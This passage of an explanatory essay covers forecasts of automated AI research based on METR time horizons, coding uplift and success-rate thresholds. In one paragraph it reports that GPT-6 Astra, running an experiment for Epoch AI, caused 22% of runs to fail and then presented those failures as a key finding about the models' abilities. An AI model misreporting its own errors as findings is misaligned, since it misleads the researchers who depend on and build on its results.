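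| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 35 min | 1 h 55 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 h 6 min | 2 h 10 min | 2 h 54 min |

One strong model put the measurements above both curves, so the shortfall in late 2025 was weak evidence of a slower trend. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and its fitting method since the 15-minute estimate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress across all the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

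Kokotajlo wrote in December that he did not know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would take a horizon of 100 years. With his other parameters unchanged, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed his forecast by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent trend, gave 2030.

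Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The update assumed faster doubling and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That cut alone removes 1.6 doublings, or seven months at 4.5 months per doubling. The effect is almost as large as that of switching from 80% to 50% in the calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

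By August the project was relying less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In their simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals.

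Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI could replace the engineers. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus one, which must rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. In the full model, the final uplift is 32, which adds only three or four months.

This method avoids choosing a success rate, but the current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as a rough lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, the wait is 44 months if the uplift is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4. He was somewhat reassured that uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue all gave him nearly the same date.

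In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that this put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole group now expects it in 2027. The new evidence concerned the speed of research, so the choice between 50% and 80% horizons had little effect on the change.

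### Forecasts at 50% and 90%

Cotra used METR's headline threshold of 50%. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In March she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, but only four of them reliably. A 50% horizon of 100 hours means an 80% horizon of 25 hours if the gap between the two is fourfold, or 10 hours if it is tenfold, as METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

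Cotra also doubts that a project lasting many months is one long task. People usually divide such projects into parts that take a few weeks. If AI agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, and every large project could be divided this way, they could make steady progress on projects of any size. The required horizon would then be about two working weeks at a high success rate, rather than Lifland's ten years. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months.

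In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, forecast horizons at both 50% and 90% success for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He expected the 50% horizon to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be only hours or days.

The 50% horizon is so long because an AI can write its own tests for such a task and keep correcting its work until it passes them. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, and the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth.

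Suppose the 50% horizon is two working years, or 4,000 hours, and the 90% horizon is 40 hours. METR's curve then has a slope of about 0.5, and the 80% horizon is about 220 hours. Jurkovic's requirement for a superhuman coder was about 250 hours. The AI's horizon would be 16 times that requirement at 50% success, slightly below it at 80%, and about a sixth of it at 90%.

Little AI research consists of tasks this easy to check, so Greenblatt did not conclude that coding was nearly automated. He estimated that 50% horizons were about 20 times longer on these tasks than on METR's, but only a third to a half as long on typical tasks inside AI companies as on METR's. His probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to a little under 30%. His median date for when AI contributes more to AI research than people do was early 2031, about a year later than Cotra's.

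## Which success rate automated AI research needs

Greenblatt expected a single AI system to have a horizon of years at 50% success but only hours or days at 90%. Whether such a system could automate AI research depends on the success rate the research requires, which depends mainly on how serious the consequences of failure are.

Suppose a researcher gives an AI a task and uses the result without checking it. The researcher would have needed T hours to do the task, and a failure that nobody notices costs L hours of work later. If the AI's chance of success is p, delegating the task saves time on average when

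(1 − p) × L < T, or p > 1 − T/L

If a failure takes up twice as much time as the task, the AI must succeed more than 50% of the time for automation to save time. The threshold rises to 80% if a failure takes up five times as much time as the task, and to 98% if it takes up 50 times as much. Thomas Kwa of METR says some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

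### When failures are cheap

If a checker catches every failure, the AI can discard bad attempts and try again. With a 50% success rate per attempt, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. With a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

A low success rate can be enough for AI research where attempts are easy to check and one success makes up for many failures. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make training code run faster. Timing the code shows how well an attempt worked, and one fast version can save time on every later training run. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. METR (2026) found in a June progress report that AI agents complete software projects worth days or weeks of expert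 work where progress is easy to verify, such as rewriting existing programs, finding security vulnerabilities and optimising code.

Retries help less when an AI keeps failing the same tasks. If a third of tasks fail every time, more attempts can't raise the success rate above about 67%. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 never solved about a third and always solved another third. If it solved each of the rest half the time, three attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 62.5%.

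Imperfect checkers are another limit. Suppose a checker passes all correct work but also a fifth of incorrect work, and the AI keeps trying until something passes. If the AI succeeds on half its attempts, one in six accepted results is wrong. If it succeeds on a tenth, almost two in three are wrong. More attempts don't change these proportions, so a less reliable AI needs a better checker to keep the same share of accepted results correct.

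### When errors build up

A long project with no human supervision can fail because of one bad step. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the project succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Its chance of success is 0.1% if p is 50%, 11% if p is 80%, and 82% if p is 98%. Even a 50% chance of finishing the project requires a 93% success rate per step.

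This calculation is too pessimistic for AI systems that succeed on only half of the steps. On METR's success curve with a slope of 1, a system that completes half of the tasks of a given length completes 9% of tasks ten times as long, far more than the calculation's 0.1%. Some long tasks may consist entirely of easy steps, and the AI may notice and fix some of its mistakes.

The chance of success depends heavily on whether the AI can repair its mistakes. Suppose the AI notices a share d of its failed steps and redoes each one until it either succeeds or fails without noticing. Its chance of getting a step right is then p / (1 − (1 − p)d). The table gives the chance of completing all ten steps.

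| Success per attempt | No failures noticed | Half noticed | 90% noticed | 99% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% | 39% | 91% |
| 80% | 11% | 31% | 78% | 98% |
| 98% | 82% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |

An AI that fails on half its attempts but notices 99% of the failures is more likely to finish the project than one that succeeds 98% of the time but never notices a failure. The table assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, so it overstates the chance of finishing a project that includes a step the AI can never do.

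AI systems do miss their own errors. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for Epoch AI, a research organisation. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who built on that finding would have carried the error into later steps.

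Kwa also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI with a longer horizon may need human help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

### Objections to the 50% headline

Some critics argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, especially at high reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-based horizon for the same models was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, Naam estimated a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's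 figure must be about 12 minutes.

OpenAI's results look much better at 50%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, 10 to 15 times Naam's 80% figure. The widest gap between the two horizons in METR's results was about tenfold, for Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of threshold may therefore matter even more in real work than on METR's tasks.

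Impossible tasks could explain part of this gap, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten were impossible and the slope were 1, the measured 80% horizon would fall by half, but the 50% horizon by only a fifth.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues more broadly that the benchmark's design isn't good enough for a leading indicator of AI progress.

Kwa had already conceded much of this in January 2026. He wrote that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. AI companies can also train their models on any kind of task a computer can grade, so benchmarks of such tasks tend to overestimate real-world performance. Applying METR's method to tasks that require using a computer visually gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa also said that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks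 to AI.

Kwa defends METR's growth rate as more important than any one model's horizon. Naam challenges that rate too, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies, though those data cover only four months at one company. At Anthropic, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, which is a ninefold increase in the odds of success. If the odds kept rising at that pace, going from 50% to 80% would take about four months, and going from 80% to 98% would take another seven.

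### Tests on real work

Automatic tests often pass work that people would reject. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. All the changes passed the benchmark's tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. If that proportion held for tasks of every length, an AI that always passed the tests would produce acceptable work only about half the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. METR cautions that better prompting or human feedback could improve the agents' results.

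Many research decisions have no automatic test. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Retrying helps little with this kind of work because a researcher has to judge every attempt.

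Epoch tested AI on tasks that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded their work by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 results that Hong and colleagues report, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. That average is not a success rate, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

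The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into practical experiments. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a test of six models, including these two newer ones. None met Epoch's standard for employees.

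Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this work. Occasional failures do little harm because a person can see at a glance whether a chart is acceptable.

Success also varies widely between kinds of work at OpenAI. Its agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. If automation requires a success rate of about 80%, the agents could take over much of the monitoring, but their success rate on the inference tasks is well below even 50%.

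### Speeding up research and replacing researchers

AI can speed up research without replacing researchers, because people can check its work and redo what it gets wrong. Suppose AI succeeds on a share p of tasks, and a person redoes every failed task from scratch. If prompting and checking take a share c of the time the person would need to do the task alone, the speedup on those tasks is 1 / (c + 1 − p).

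| AI's success rate | Speedup if checking takes 10% of the task's time | Speedup if checking takes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7× | 1.0× |
| 80% | 3.3× | 1.4× |
| 98% | 8.3× | 1.9× |

An AI that succeeds on 50% of tasks is useful if people can check its work quickly, but it saves no time if checking takes half as long as doing the task. If people spend 10% of the original time on checking, even a perfect AI cannot speed up the work more than tenfold. To replace the researchers, AI would have to do the checking too. Kwa says that turning a time horizon into a research speedup requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

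Such data are hard to collect. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial of developers working with and without AI was probably missing the most active AI users. Developers expected so much from AI that they were increasingly unwilling to work without it, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's uplift pilot in November 2026 gave a figure of 1.8. If checking the AI's work took 10% of a task's time, the AI would need a success rate of only about 54% to produce a speedup of 1.8.

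The evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR examined the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI progress there had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully assess how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

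If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress on algorithms is proportional to

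√(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling research progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as research advances, so Cotra suggests that the current speedup may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report one of about twelvefold.

Cotra's tenfold figure means AI helps as much as if every researcher could think, talk and work ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration", and in April 2026 it judged even a fourfold effect at Anthropic very unlikely. Anthropic's engineers contribute eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa argued in July that the eightfold increase still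 implies a more than twofold speedup for individual researchers.

If checking takes 10% of a task's time, a fourfold speedup requires an 85% success rate. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's AI must be quite reliable on the tasks researchers give it, or its failures must be unusually quick to find and fix.

Neither OpenAI nor METR has described an AI that can replace researchers. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

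METR's June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 found a similar limit. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

A forecast that considers only when AI will fully replace researchers can miss large effects that come earlier. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. An AI that is reliable enough to speed up its developers may also lead sooner to one that can replace them.
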